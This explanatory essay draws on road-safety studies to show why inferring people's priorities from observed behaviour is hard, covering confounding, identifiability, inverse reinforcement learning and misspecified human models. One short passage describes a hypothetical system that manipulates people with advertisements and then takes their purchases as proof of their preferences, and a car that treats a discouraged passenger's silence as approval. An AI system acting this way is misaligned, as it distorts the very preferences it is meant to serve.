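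Drivers do not always slow down near schools. At Shadle Park High School in Washington State, 403 of the 409 drivers observed while beacons were flashing to signal a 20 mph limit exceeded it, more than half by over 10 mph. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2024) concluded that drivers were not adjusting their speed to the beacons at all. This is one site, and Faulks and colleagues found that flashing signs did slow drivers entering school zones in New South Wales. But a learner trained only on the Shadle Park data would infer that an open school makes no difference to drivers' speed.

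### Queues, speed humps and cameras

Even where drivers slow down near a school, something else may be the cause. Traffic could be a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the context and the behaviour and so creates a misleading link between them. Parents' cars fill the street when children arrive and leave, and a driver stuck behind them goes slowly whether or not she cares about children. Faulks and colleagues found that drivers kept to the limit better when traffic was heavier. At Sacajawea Middle School, another site studied by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2024), two-thirds of drivers exceeded 25 mph in the morning school period, when traffic was lighter. A learner without a record of traffic would attribute some of the slowing it causes to the presence of children.

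Street design can also slow drivers. Elsegood, Thompson and Ponte (2026), in *School zone speed compliance in the ACT, Australia*, found better compliance in zones with speed humps, narrowed lanes or pedestrian crossings. A driver may brake for a hump only to protect her car. If councils put humps mostly near schools, a learner that doesn't record them will overestimate how cautiously people drive near schools without humps.

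Speed cameras offer a cleaner test, because Toronto has installed and then removed them, so speeds can be compared at the same schools with and without cameras. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* describes a study of mobile cameras in 250 school zones from July 2020 to December 2022. According to Toronto Metropolitan University (2025), whose researchers worked on the study, the cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles by 45 per cent and the number travelling more than 20 km/h over the limit by 87 per cent. Speeding returned to its previous level after the cameras were removed.

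The province then ended camera enforcement in November 2025. CP24 (2026) reported that city staff compared speeds before and after at 104 locations and found increases at 101. The number of drivers at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by nearly 400 per cent. Something else may have raised speeds over those months, but it would have had to do so at almost every site, and the earlier study had found the same pattern.

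A learner trained on driving data from Toronto's school streets while the cameras were running, with no record of the cameras' locations, would have found that drivers were very careful near schools, whatever their motives. It would have predicted the same care for the following spring.

### How much room cyclists get

In *How much space do drivers provide when passing cyclists?*, Beck, Chong and colleagues (2019) put sensors on the bicycles of 60 people in Melbourne, which had no legal minimum passing distance at the time. The cyclists rode as usual for a week or two, and motor vehicles passed them 18,527 times. The median gap between the vehicle and the end of the handlebars was 173 cm, and 5.9 per cent of passes left less than a metre.

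A learner would find little sign in the data of a limit at one metre, the distance that other Australian states had adopted for slower roads. About 1.4 per cent of the gaps were between 60 and 79 cm, 3.8 per cent between 80 and 99, and 8.2 per cent between 100 and 119. Passes become steadily rarer as the gap narrows, with no sudden drop below a metre, which looks more like a growing reluctance to come close than a fixed limit that drivers try to keep.

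The results also depend heavily on who is riding. The average gap ranged from 147 cm for one cyclist to 230 cm for another, and the share of passes under a metre ranged from 0.9 to 29.9 per cent. Beck and colleagues suspect that the cyclists' riding or choice of route played a part. A learner trained on only one cyclist's recordings could badly misestimate how much room the city's drivers leave.

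Since March 2023, Austria has required drivers to leave 1.5 metres when passing cyclists in town and 2 metres elsewhere. *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance* (Fian, Hauger and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,399 passes that volunteer cyclists recorded there between July 2021 and October 2025. Drivers left an average of 1.44 metres in urban areas and 1.59 in rural ones. About 40 per cent of the urban passes met the new legal distance, but only 19 per cent of the rural ones did. As in Canberra's school zones, drivers adjusted in the direction the law requires, but not by enough. A learner that recorded only compliance would wrongly infer that drivers cared less about cyclists in the countryside.

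These figures mix passes from before and after the law changed, so they do not show its effect. The cyclists also had to press a button to confirm each pass. If they were more likely to press it after a frightening pass, the true averages are higher.

### A painted line and a hidden cause

After adjusting for vehicle type, speed limit and whether the pass was near an intersection, Beck and colleagues found that drivers on roads without parked cars left cyclists 27 cm less room where there was a painted bicycle lane. They suggest that drivers who share a lane with a cyclist have to overtake deliberately, while those with a clear lane ahead carry on and think less about the gap. Fian and colleagues also found smaller gaps beside advisory bicycle lanes in Austria, 1.07 metres compared with 1.43 on ordinary urban roads, but they did not adjust for other differences between the roads.

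A learner would infer from the Melbourne data that drivers give less priority to a cyclist's space when there is a painted line. A car that acted on this would pass closer to cyclists in painted lanes.

But Beck and colleagues could not get reliable data on the width of the lanes. Width may influence where a council paints a bicycle lane, and it certainly influences how much room a driver can leave. The invented figures below show what could happen if most painted lanes were on narrow roads.

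| | No painted lane | Painted lane |
|---|---|---|
| Wide roads | 200 cm (80% of passes) | 205 cm (20% of passes) |
| Narrow roads | 150 cm (20% of passes) | 155 cm (80% of passes) |
| All roads together | 190 cm | 165 cm |

On both wide and narrow roads, drivers leave cyclists 5 cm more room where there is a painted lane. But a learner that doesn't record road width has only the combined figures in the bottom row, so it infers that drivers leave 25 cm less. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and collecting more passes of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in its error. On a wide road with a painted lane, a car that followed the bottom row would leave 165 cm where human drivers leave 205 cm.

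The remedy is to record the width and compare roads of similar width. Nolan, Sinclair and Savage (2021), in *Are bicycle lanes effective?*, did this with 46,769 passes of 162 cyclists in four Australian cities. They measured lane widths on aerial images where they could. They also allowed for the speed limit, the number of lanes, the type of vehicle, what was on the kerb side of the cyclist and differences between cyclists.

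They found that drivers left 1.4 cm more room on average beside a painted lane, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.0 cm. The 27 cm penalty had disappeared, but the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit was in the closest passes. The closest 5 per cent were within about 93 cm without a painted lane and within about 101 cm with one, while the median rose by only about 1 cm. The share of passes under a metre fell by 1.7 percentage points, a statistically clear result.

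Painted lanes would seem to make little difference if a learner predicts the average gap, but would seem to help if it predicts dangerous passes, meaning those under a metre. The second result is more useful for a car because cyclists have most reason to care about these close passes.

Physical barriers made a much larger difference. Drivers left 53 cm more room beside protected lanes, and none of the 170 recorded passes there was closer than a metre. This extra room is weak evidence of drivers' priorities, because a raised kerb or similar barrier keeps careless drivers away too.

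### Was road width really to blame?

Nolan and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to flaws in the earlier study, including its lack of data on width. The criticism is reasonable, but their own figures suggest that width was not the whole problem. Before any adjustment, their average gap was 168 cm with no bicycle lane and 170 cm with an ordinary painted one, compared with 196 cm and 164 cm in Melbourne. If width alone explained the smaller gap with painted lanes in Melbourne, Nolan and colleagues' unadjusted figures should show a similar difference, unless their cyclists used a very different mix of roads.

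The two teams also counted different things as a pass. Nolan and colleagues used a rear camera and excluded any vehicle that was never in the lane nearest the cyclist. Beck and colleagues had only a forward-facing camera, so they could not tell which lane a vehicle had come from. A driver already in the next lane leaves plenty of room without moving over for the cyclist. If this happened more often on roads without bicycle lanes, it would make those roads look better than they were.

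The two studies also defined bicycle lanes differently. Beck and colleagues counted only marked spaces dedicated to cyclists, while Nolan and colleagues included any part of the road where a bicycle could travel but a motor vehicle usually would not, such as the shoulder. A cyclist on a broad shoulder would therefore count as having a lane only in Nolan's study. If drivers leave such cyclists a lot of room, this difference would raise the average without a lane in Beck's study and the average with a lane in Nolan's, which is the pattern in the results.

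Analysing both sets of recordings with the same definitions would test these explanations. Until then, Nolan and colleagues' result is the better guide to the effect of paint, because they compared similar roads. But adding a feature for width might not have been enough for a learner to correct the Melbourne result, because someone also has to decide what counts as a lane and as overtaking, and a learner takes those decisions as given.

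### The helmet dispute

For a study published in 2007, the psychologist Ian Walker cycled around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors that measured how closely drivers overtook him. He was the only cyclist in the study, which covered 2,355 passes. He kept to set distances from the kerb and sometimes wore a helmet. Drivers came closer when he wore it, and he suggested that they saw a cyclist in a helmet as less at risk.

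Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, re-analysed Walker's data. In the raw data, drivers left him 8.5 cm more room when he rode without a helmet, but his position on the road was a confounder. Drivers left more room when he was close to the kerb, and he was at his closest position, 25 cm from it, in about 35 per cent of the passes without a helmet and 21 per cent of those with one. After they adjusted for his position, the size of the vehicle and the city, a difference of 5.8 cm remained, so confounding had exaggerated the effect of the helmet by almost half.

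They then looked only at passes closer than a metre, which made up 5.2 per cent of the passes with a helmet and 4.1 per cent of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that helmets were not associated with close passing.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Only 109 passes were under a metre, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds of such a pass runs from 24 per cent lower with a helmet to 68 per cent higher. Olivier and Walter also argued that Walker's sample was too large, and showed that the effect often lost its significance in smaller samples drawn from it. But a small effect would often lose significance in smaller samples even if it were real.

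They argue more convincingly that the helmet mattered mainly when drivers were already leaving plenty of room. Passes wider than two metres averaged 2.22 metres with the helmet and 2.29 without, while narrower passes showed no clear difference. A learner that fitted a single average effect would give every cyclist in a helmet 5.8 cm less room, even on tight passes, where the evidence for doing so is weak. The data are also limited because they come from one cyclist, who knew when he was wearing the helmet and may have ridden differently.

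When Walker rode 1.25 metres from the kerb instead of 25 cm, the gap drivers left him shrank by 28 cm after adjustment. He had moved a metre towards them, so they must have moved over by about 72 cm. A learner that recorded only the gap would wrongly conclude that drivers cared less about a cyclist further from the kerb.

### Making way for an ambulance

Prohn and Herbig studied 172 videos from German ambulances and emergency doctors' cars on their way to emergencies between 2014 and 2017. The videos showed 1,177 right-of-way situations, mostly at red lights and junctions. Traffic ahead obstructed the emergency vehicle in only 2.1 per cent of them.

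This suggests drivers almost always make way, but often nobody needed to. In 77.4 per cent of the situations, the vehicle had at least one clear lane or no traffic ahead. Some of those lanes may have been clear because drivers had already moved aside, which the video could not always show.

Prohn and Herbig also recorded what cross traffic and oncoming traffic did.

| Cross or oncoming traffic | Share of situations |
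|---|---|
| Nobody the ambulance driver had to watch for | 58.1% |
| Others were standing or stopping | 19.0% |
| Somebody was moving at first, then let the ambulance pass | 14.4% |
| Somebody did not notice the ambulance and did not let it pass | 8.5% |

The share of situations in which somebody failed to give way depends on which situations a learner includes. It was 8.5 per cent of all situations and about 20 per cent of those where other road users were present. It rises to 37 per cent if the learner also leaves out people who were standing or stopping, since some may have been waiting at a red light anyway.

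None of these percentages measures how much drivers care about the patient. A driver who hasn't noticed an ambulance isn't choosing her own journey over it. Prohn and Herbig did not assess whether other drivers had made mistakes, and they note that drivers who stayed put may have had no space to get out of the way.

A survey can ask drivers what they would do if they noticed an ambulance. Alwidyan, Alrawashdeh and Oteir (2024), in *Attitude and Behavior of Road Users Responding to EMS Ambulances*, questioned 1,302 licence holders in northern Jordan, where the law requires drivers to move right and stop without blocking an intersection. Of these, 97.7 per cent said they always responded properly. Most said they were likely to move right (91.4 per cent) and slow down (86.6 per cent), but only 54.4 per cent said they were likely to pull over. By the researchers' standard, which required both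 moving right and pulling over, 47.9 per cent would respond inappropriately.

A machine watching these drivers would see many drift to the right and keep going, and might infer that they would give up a little time for an ambulance but not much. Alwidyan and colleagues suggest that many drivers don't know the procedure. If so, they want to give way but don't know how, and a car that imitated them would copy the mistake. The researchers' other explanation is that drivers are unwilling to give way. In an earlier Jordanian survey, more than half the participants thought that ambulance drivers used their lights and sirens too much or without an emergency. The high share who said they would slow down fits ignorance better, but people may overstate their good behaviour in a questionnaire.

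About 65 per cent of drivers said they would cross a red light to make way for an ambulance, and a similar share believed this was allowed. Alwidyan and colleagues regard crossing as dangerous and unlawful, although they admit Jordan's rules for drivers in this situation are unclear. A car trained on recordings of such drivers would learn that making way for an ambulance takes priority over stopping at a red light, but it would not learn when crossing is safe.

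About a third (34.1 per cent) admitted they would follow a passing ambulance to get through the traffic. Many of them would presumably make way for it first, so a recording that ended as the ambulance went by would capture only their considerate behaviour.

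## Why can the same behaviour fit different priorities?

Drivers in Toronto slowed down on school streets while speed cameras were running, and sped up again once the cameras were gone. While the cameras were there, drivers could have slowed down because they cared about the children or because they feared a fine.

### Children or cameras

In the earlier calculation, 80 per cent of drivers chose 50 km/h on an ordinary street and the rest chose 40, while only 20 per cent chose 50 beside an open school. Suppose that every school has a speed camera that runs exactly when the school is open, and that the learner has a perfect record of when schools are open and cameras are running. It can attribute the whole change to either the school or the camera. The table shows the share of drivers that each explanation predicts will choose 50 km/h.

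| Situation | Drivers care about children | Drivers fear cameras |
|---|---|---|
| School closed, camera off | 80% | 80% |
| School open, camera on | 20% | 20% |
| School closed, camera on | 80% | 20% |
| School open, camera off | 20% | 80% |

The recordings cover only the top two rows, where the explanations predict the same behaviour. If drivers slowed down to protect children, but a car learned from them to slow down only for working cameras, it would speed past a school whose camera had broken.

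Mixtures of the two explanations also fit. The school and the camera together must shift the log-odds by 2.77 towards the lower speed, but any split between them fits equally well. For example, the camera could contribute a shift of 4 towards the lower speed and the school a shift of 1.23 towards the higher one. That would mean drivers prefer to speed past children, and that 93 per cent of them would choose 50 beside an open school with the camera off.

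The problem here is *identifiability*, which means whether any amount of this kind of data could single out one explanation. Observing more weekday mornings would not help. The learner lacked a record of road width in the dispute about painted bicycle lanes, but here nothing is missing from the record.

Observing a few cars on a Saturday with the camera left on would help a lot to tell the two priorities apart. Each driver is then four times as likely to choose 50 if drivers care about children than if they fear cameras, and four times as likely to choose 40 if they fear cameras than if they care about children. If eight out of ten choose 50, the evidence favours care for children by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1.

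### Rewards that fit anything

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the term degeneracy for the general problem that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every way of behaving is optimal under this reward, so it fits any behaviour we observe. If nothing matters to a driver, passing the school at 40 is as good as passing it at 50.

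*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this example is misleading because it does not carry over to maximum entropy models. Under such a model, a driver whose reward was always zero would choose 40 and 50 equally often, so an 80–20 split rules out the zero reward.

But a maximum entropy learner still has too few facts to work with. Take 100 situations with five possible actions in each, which makes 500 unknown rewards. The behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each situation must add up to one. The learner is therefore free to choose one number, h, for each situation. Rawat and Rust give the formula for the resulting rewards, all of which fit equally well:

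r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s)

Here r(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in situation s, and β is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This change is called potential-based reward shaping. It leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged because she loses whatever she gained from entering a situation when she leaves it.

Suppose a driver approaching a school dislikes braking (−1) but values arriving slowly (+5), with no discounting. On a dry road the brake always works, so braking is worth −1 + 5 = 4 to her. If we set h to 5 for arriving slowly and to 0 for everything else, we get an altered reward that gives 4 for braking itself and nothing for arriving slowly. She would drive the same way under either reward.

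Then the road freezes, and the brake has only a one-in-ten chance of slowing the car. Under her original reward, braking is now worth −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so a planner would search for another way to arrive slowly, such as easing off earlier. Under the altered reward, braking is still worth 4, so the planner would keep braking even though it rarely slows the car. Rawat and Rust warn that an automated car could fail like this in the countryside if it learned its rewards in a city without separating preferences from the way city traffic moves.

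The learner also can't separate how strongly a driver prefers something from how reliably she acts on her preferences. With a number k for reliability, the model of her choice of speed becomes

ln [P(50) / P(40)] = k × [reward(50) − reward(40)]

Beside the open school, the left side is −1.39. This fits both a reliable driver (k = 10) with a mild preference of 0.139 for the lower speed and an erratic driver (k = 0.1) with a strong preference of 13.9. The ambiguity is fairly harmless if k is the same everywhere, because k cancels out when the learner compares the school with seconds of delay. It matters if drivers pay more attention near schools, because fixing k would make the extra attention look like extra concern. If k is negative, the driver tends to choose the option she likes least, so slowing down near children would suggest that she prefers to go fast.

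### An endless supply of rules

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a simpler version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. Both rules fit every sum she had done before, and so do endless others.

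A driver might likewise be following the rule "slow down beside open schools until the end of 2030, then speed up". A learner would reject this rule because a simpler one fits the same recordings. Simplicity helps decide which guess is more likely, but Kripke did not think it answered his sceptic, who asked what makes it true that someone meant "plus". A learner that only needs to make good predictions does not have to answer that question.

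Another of Kripke's arguments is harder to ignore. One reply to the sceptic is that the rule a person follows is whatever she is disposed to do. But people are disposed to make mistakes, and this reply would make every mistake the correct application of some strange rule. To call something a mistake, an observer needs an independent idea of what the person was trying to do.

### The driver who missed the sign

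Suppose a driver passes an open school at 50 km/h because he didn't see the sign. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) would describe him by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes his biases and lapses. The observer has to infer both from his behaviour alone, but for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly what he did. The table applies this argument to the driver.

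| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time and keep children safe | Sensibly, given what he has noticed |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever he wants |
| To drive at exactly the speeds he does drive at | By taking the best immediate option |
| To avoid exactly those speeds | By taking the worst immediate option |
| To waste time and endanger children | By doing the opposite of what would serve his aims, given what he has noticed |

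All five pairs predict the same driving everywhere, including on a Saturday with the camera on. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching.

Occam's razor is the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, and it favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. On this measure, it is very simple to explain a driver's behaviour by saying he wants nothing and acts by habit, because a description of the behaviour is nearly the whole explanation. Any other explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. The sensible explanation, that the driver wants children to be safe, can also be reversed by putting a minus sign on both the reward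 and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. So simplicity gives no reason to prefer it to the explanation that he wants to endanger children and always gets it wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. These judgements vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions in a survey. Their case against relying on simplicity alone doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the version with reversed signs is about as simple as the original in any reasonable programming language. They also considered counting the program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither seems to solve the problem.

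People still work out each other's wants and mistakes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. If the driver finally notices the children, brakes hard and looks horrified, a witness will conclude that he had missed the sign, because she assumes that people look horrified at things they didn't mean to do. This is a very good assumption, but she could not have learned it from behaviour alone. The result therefore does not rule out a learner that starts with a few such assumptions and infers the rest from data, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann hope for.

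Evidence about what a person is thinking or paying attention to might also help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These aims are opposites, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them. For the driver, an eye tracker might show that he never looked at the sign. Someone would still have to interpret the measurements, since a driver can look straight at a sign without taking it in.

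### What a wrong model of people does

In practice, a learner has to assume some planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard planners are known to be wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried both adding human weaknesses to these planners by hand and learning the planner from data, but learning it also requires assumptions, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

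In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how a model of a person can misjudge what the person can do, what they know or what they are planning. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant would conclude that the person wanted a walk, not a drink. It would also conclude that the driver who missed the sign didn't care about children.

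Observing more drivers does not remove the error. Suppose some drivers passing the open school miss the sign and choose their speed as they would on an ordinary street. The observed share driving at 50 km/h is still 20 per cent. The value of slowing down in the last column uses the earlier conversion, in which 3.6 seconds are worth 1.39 units.

| Drivers who miss the sign | Share at 50 km/h among those who notice it | Value of slowing down for the school |
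|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7.2 seconds |
| 10% | 13% | 8.5 seconds |
| 20% | 5% | 11.2 seconds |
| 25% | 0% | No upper limit |

Every row fits the traffic equally well, from the one where everyone sees the sign and cares moderately about it to the one where a quarter of drivers don't see it and the rest always slow down. A learner that assumes every driver sees the sign will estimate 7.2 seconds with great confidence, and a car that uses this estimate will be less careful than a driver who knows the school is there.

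Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner modelled her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole episode to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. Another learner allowed for her giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

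A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about a person's priorities. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model with the correct goal could score worse than that if it had even small flaws. In driving, a model that ignored children could predict nearly every minute of a year's trips and still be wrong in the few seconds when a child steps into the road.

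Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. An error in k does not increase this distance. But they prove that a learner with even a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of a learner that is slightly wrong about how actions change the situation, such as how well the brakes work. They also find that the standard models offer no useful guarantee against small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when a learner has only a sample of it.

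Reward shaping shows why a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a reward function gives a driver 9,900 points for entering a school street and deducts 10,000 when she leaves it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction is worth 9,900 when she enters, so the two cancel and do not affect her behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore cannot infer from her behaviour whether the bonus exists. With a factor of 0.98, the deduction is worth only 9,800, so driving past the school gains her 100 points, which could easily outweigh all her ordinary concerns about time and safety.

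These results describe the worst case, and few engineers would consider a reward with a bonus of 9,900 for entering a street. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of travel time, speed near children and passing distance excludes the strange bonus, but also excludes anything else the engineer left out.

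### Watching the same people in different conditions

The most direct way to resolve this ambiguity is to collect more varied data. Removing Toronto's cameras provided some, because it changed one of the two suspected causes of slowing while the schools stayed open. The speeding that followed is good evidence that the cameras caused much of the slowing attributed to them. But many drivers kept to the limit without cameras, so the speeding does not show that drivers were indifferent to children.

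A mathematical result also supports this approach. Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes the same agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. On the icy road, for example, a driver who stops pressing the brake when it no longer slows the car evidently didn't value braking for its own sake. With limited data, the environments must differ a lot, because small differences leave large errors in the estimated reward.

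The driver must also want the same things and choose in the same way in both environments. On an icy road she may be frightened, which could change how she chooses. The people on the road may differ too. Saturday's drivers include fewer commuters, so they might pass the closed school at a different speed for reasons unrelated to the school or the camera.

Steinhardt and Evans raise a related problem with data that doesn't follow individuals. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points in the polls, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Roadside speed counts have the same problem. GPS records of the same drivers over several weeks would show who changed, but even these records would not distinguish between the five explanations of the driver who missed the sign, because all five make the same predictions in every condition.

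### Assumptions that settle the question

Economists often get a unique answer by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust call this action an anchor. With 100 situations, the anchor rewards supply exactly the 100 missing numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor rewards can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions elsewhere.

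In the two-speed example, suppose the learner fixes the reward for driving at 40 km/h at zero on every street. Driving at 50 is then worth 1.39 on an ordinary street and −1.39 beside the open school. If it fixes the reward for 50 at zero instead, driving at 40 is worth −1.39 on the ordinary street and 1.39 beside the school. Both sets of rewards predict the same speeds, so observed speeds alone cannot determine which is right.

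The drivers now choose between two streets that are identical except for the school. The maximum entropy model sums exp(reward) over the speeds available on each street and divides the drivers between the streets in proportion to these sums.

| Anchor | Total for ordinary street | Total for school street | Drivers who choose the school street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h is worth zero | 5 | 1.25 | 20% |
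| 50 km/h is worth zero | 1.25 | 5 | 80% |

So one anchor implies that drivers avoid the school and the other that they seek it out, and the speeds they choose fit both equally well.

Sometimes one option has an obvious value that can serve as the anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which researchers could reasonably assume that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. Fixing the reward can also make it possible to infer beliefs. In another study, researchers could estimate what professional tennis players believed about the effect of their serves because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Driving at 40 past a school has no obvious value to use as an anchor. But some predictions don't depend on the anchor, as the identical predictions for speed show, and Rawat and Rust cite work on identifying which ones these are.

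A designer can also choose the priorities openly instead of inferring them. Koev's (2026) master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, addresses recordings that mix considerate and aggressive drivers. A learner that fits one reward to an even mixture may settle on either style arbitrarily or switch between them. Koev adds a term that favours a chosen balance between the car's own progress and its effect on its neighbours. In grid worlds and a simulated intersection, this steered the car towards the chosen style. The target is easy for a regulator to inspect, but it comes from the designer, so it is not evidence about what drivers want.

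### Averaging over every reward that fits

A learner could also plan using all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli argue that picking one arbitrarily is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst case can be too cautious, so they propose planning with the average, or *centroid*, of these rewards. Giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits favours some behaviours before the learner has observed anything, so they choose the set of rewards to remove this bias.

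If the learner assumes that the expert always acts optimally, the resulting average is 1 for each action she took in a situation and 0 for every other action there. Under the maximum entropy model, it is the logarithm of how often she takes the action, which gives −0.22 for driving at 50 on the ordinary street and −1.61 for driving at 40. Rawat and Rust mention the same formula as a "trivial estimator" that fits any behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

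Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the average is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the original environment, if the model of how she chooses is right. In a new environment, planning with the average mostly repeats her actions. They tested this on a grid with the direction buttons reversed, so pressing "right" moved the traveller left. The planner still favoured the buttons the expert had pressed in the squares she had visited. On the icy road, the average would likewise reward a driver for pressing the brake, whether or not the car slowed down.

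The average therefore loses much of the advantage that IRL was supposed to have over copying. In situations the expert never visited, the version for optimal experts scores all actions alike, so it would have no direct preference between 40 and 50 outside a closed school with the camera on. This reflects the evidence, but a car still has to choose a speed. Most people would want it to slow down when in doubt, because a child's safety matters more than a few lost seconds. That preference is itself one of the priorities the car was meant to learn, so someone would have to specify it.

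### Asking instead of only watching

The remaining reply is to let the machine interact with people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version of IRL in which the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to find out what it doesn't know. A car that can't tell whether its passenger cares about children's safety or fears speed cameras could slow to 40 outside the closed school and see what the passenger says. "The school's shut, you can speed up" and "careful, there's a camera" would point to different priorities, so one remark could be more informative than a very large number of weekday recordings.

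Early versions of cooperative IRL were too slow for large problems because computation grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor by using the human's knowledge of the reward, and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot did better because it interpreted them as teaching. But these strategies were computed for an ideal human and robot. A real passenger may be half asleep, and a robot that interprets every remark as deliberate teaching could learn the wrong thing.

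Inverse reward design applies a similar idea to the engineer who writes the reward. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, given the task the engineer had in mind. Suppose an engineer tested a car only on streets where cameras run during school hours, and wrote a penalty for driving at 50 past an active camera. A car that took the penalty literally would have no reason to slow down for an open school with a broken camera. With inverse reward design, the car could recognise that a penalty for speeding past open schools would have worked equally well in the tests, so it would have a reason to slow down there too. The survey reports that the method made undesirable behaviour less likely in experiments. The method still needs a list of possible rewards that includes the true one.

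Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to interaction, because an answer is a kind of behaviour. A passenger who says "slow down" might want to slow down, or might always say the opposite of what she wants. The machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is one of the safest assumptions it can make, and it lets the machine use the contextual questions described earlier.

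A machine that interacts with people can also change how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Similarly, if a car braked too sharply whenever a passenger asked it to slow down, she might stop asking, and the car might then record her silence as approval.

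## Does common behaviour show what people think is right?

Even a passenger who always says what she means tells the car only what she wants, which may not be what she thinks is right. A machine that learns from traffic has the same problem on a larger scale. All 147 of the Sydney drivers with GPS units broke a speed limit at some point, but they probably don't all approve of speeding past children.

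*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. Descriptive norms influence us because common behaviour is a clue to what works. If every car ahead moves into the left lane, something is probably blocking the right one. Injunctive norms influence us because others will think better or worse of us for what we do. In one of the paper's experiments, people littered more in a place that was already littered, although few people approve of littering anywhere. A machine that only counted litter would learn how people behave in clean and dirty places, but not that they disapprove of littering in both.

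What people commonly do usually matches what they think is right. Nearly everyone stops at red lights, for example, and nearly everyone thinks drivers should. Common behaviour is therefore reasonable evidence of people's views, but a recording of the behaviour looks the same whether or not people approve of it.

### Hart's observer at the traffic lights

Hart made a related argument in *The Concept of Law*. He imagined someone who watches a traffic signal and reports only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign of what drivers will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. For the drivers, a red light is also a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't.

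Suppose 98 per cent of drivers stop at a red light, and 98 per cent steer around a pothole. To a learner that records only movements, these regularities are equally strong. But other drivers will be angry with someone who runs the light and feel sorry for someone who hits the pothole.

The observer could record the anger too. Hart accepted that such an observer might predict quite accurately when people would meet with hostility, but he thought the observer would still miss that drivers regard breaking the rule as a justification for it. The difference affects behaviour when nobody is watching, because a driver who accepts the rule would still have a reason to wait at the light at three in the morning, while a car that had learned only to avoid angry reactions would not.

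### Who drivers stop for

Traffic shows some regular patterns that few drivers would defend. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three White men to a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Observers recorded 88 crossings involving 173 drivers. Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men before one gave way, and the Black men waited 32 per cent longer.

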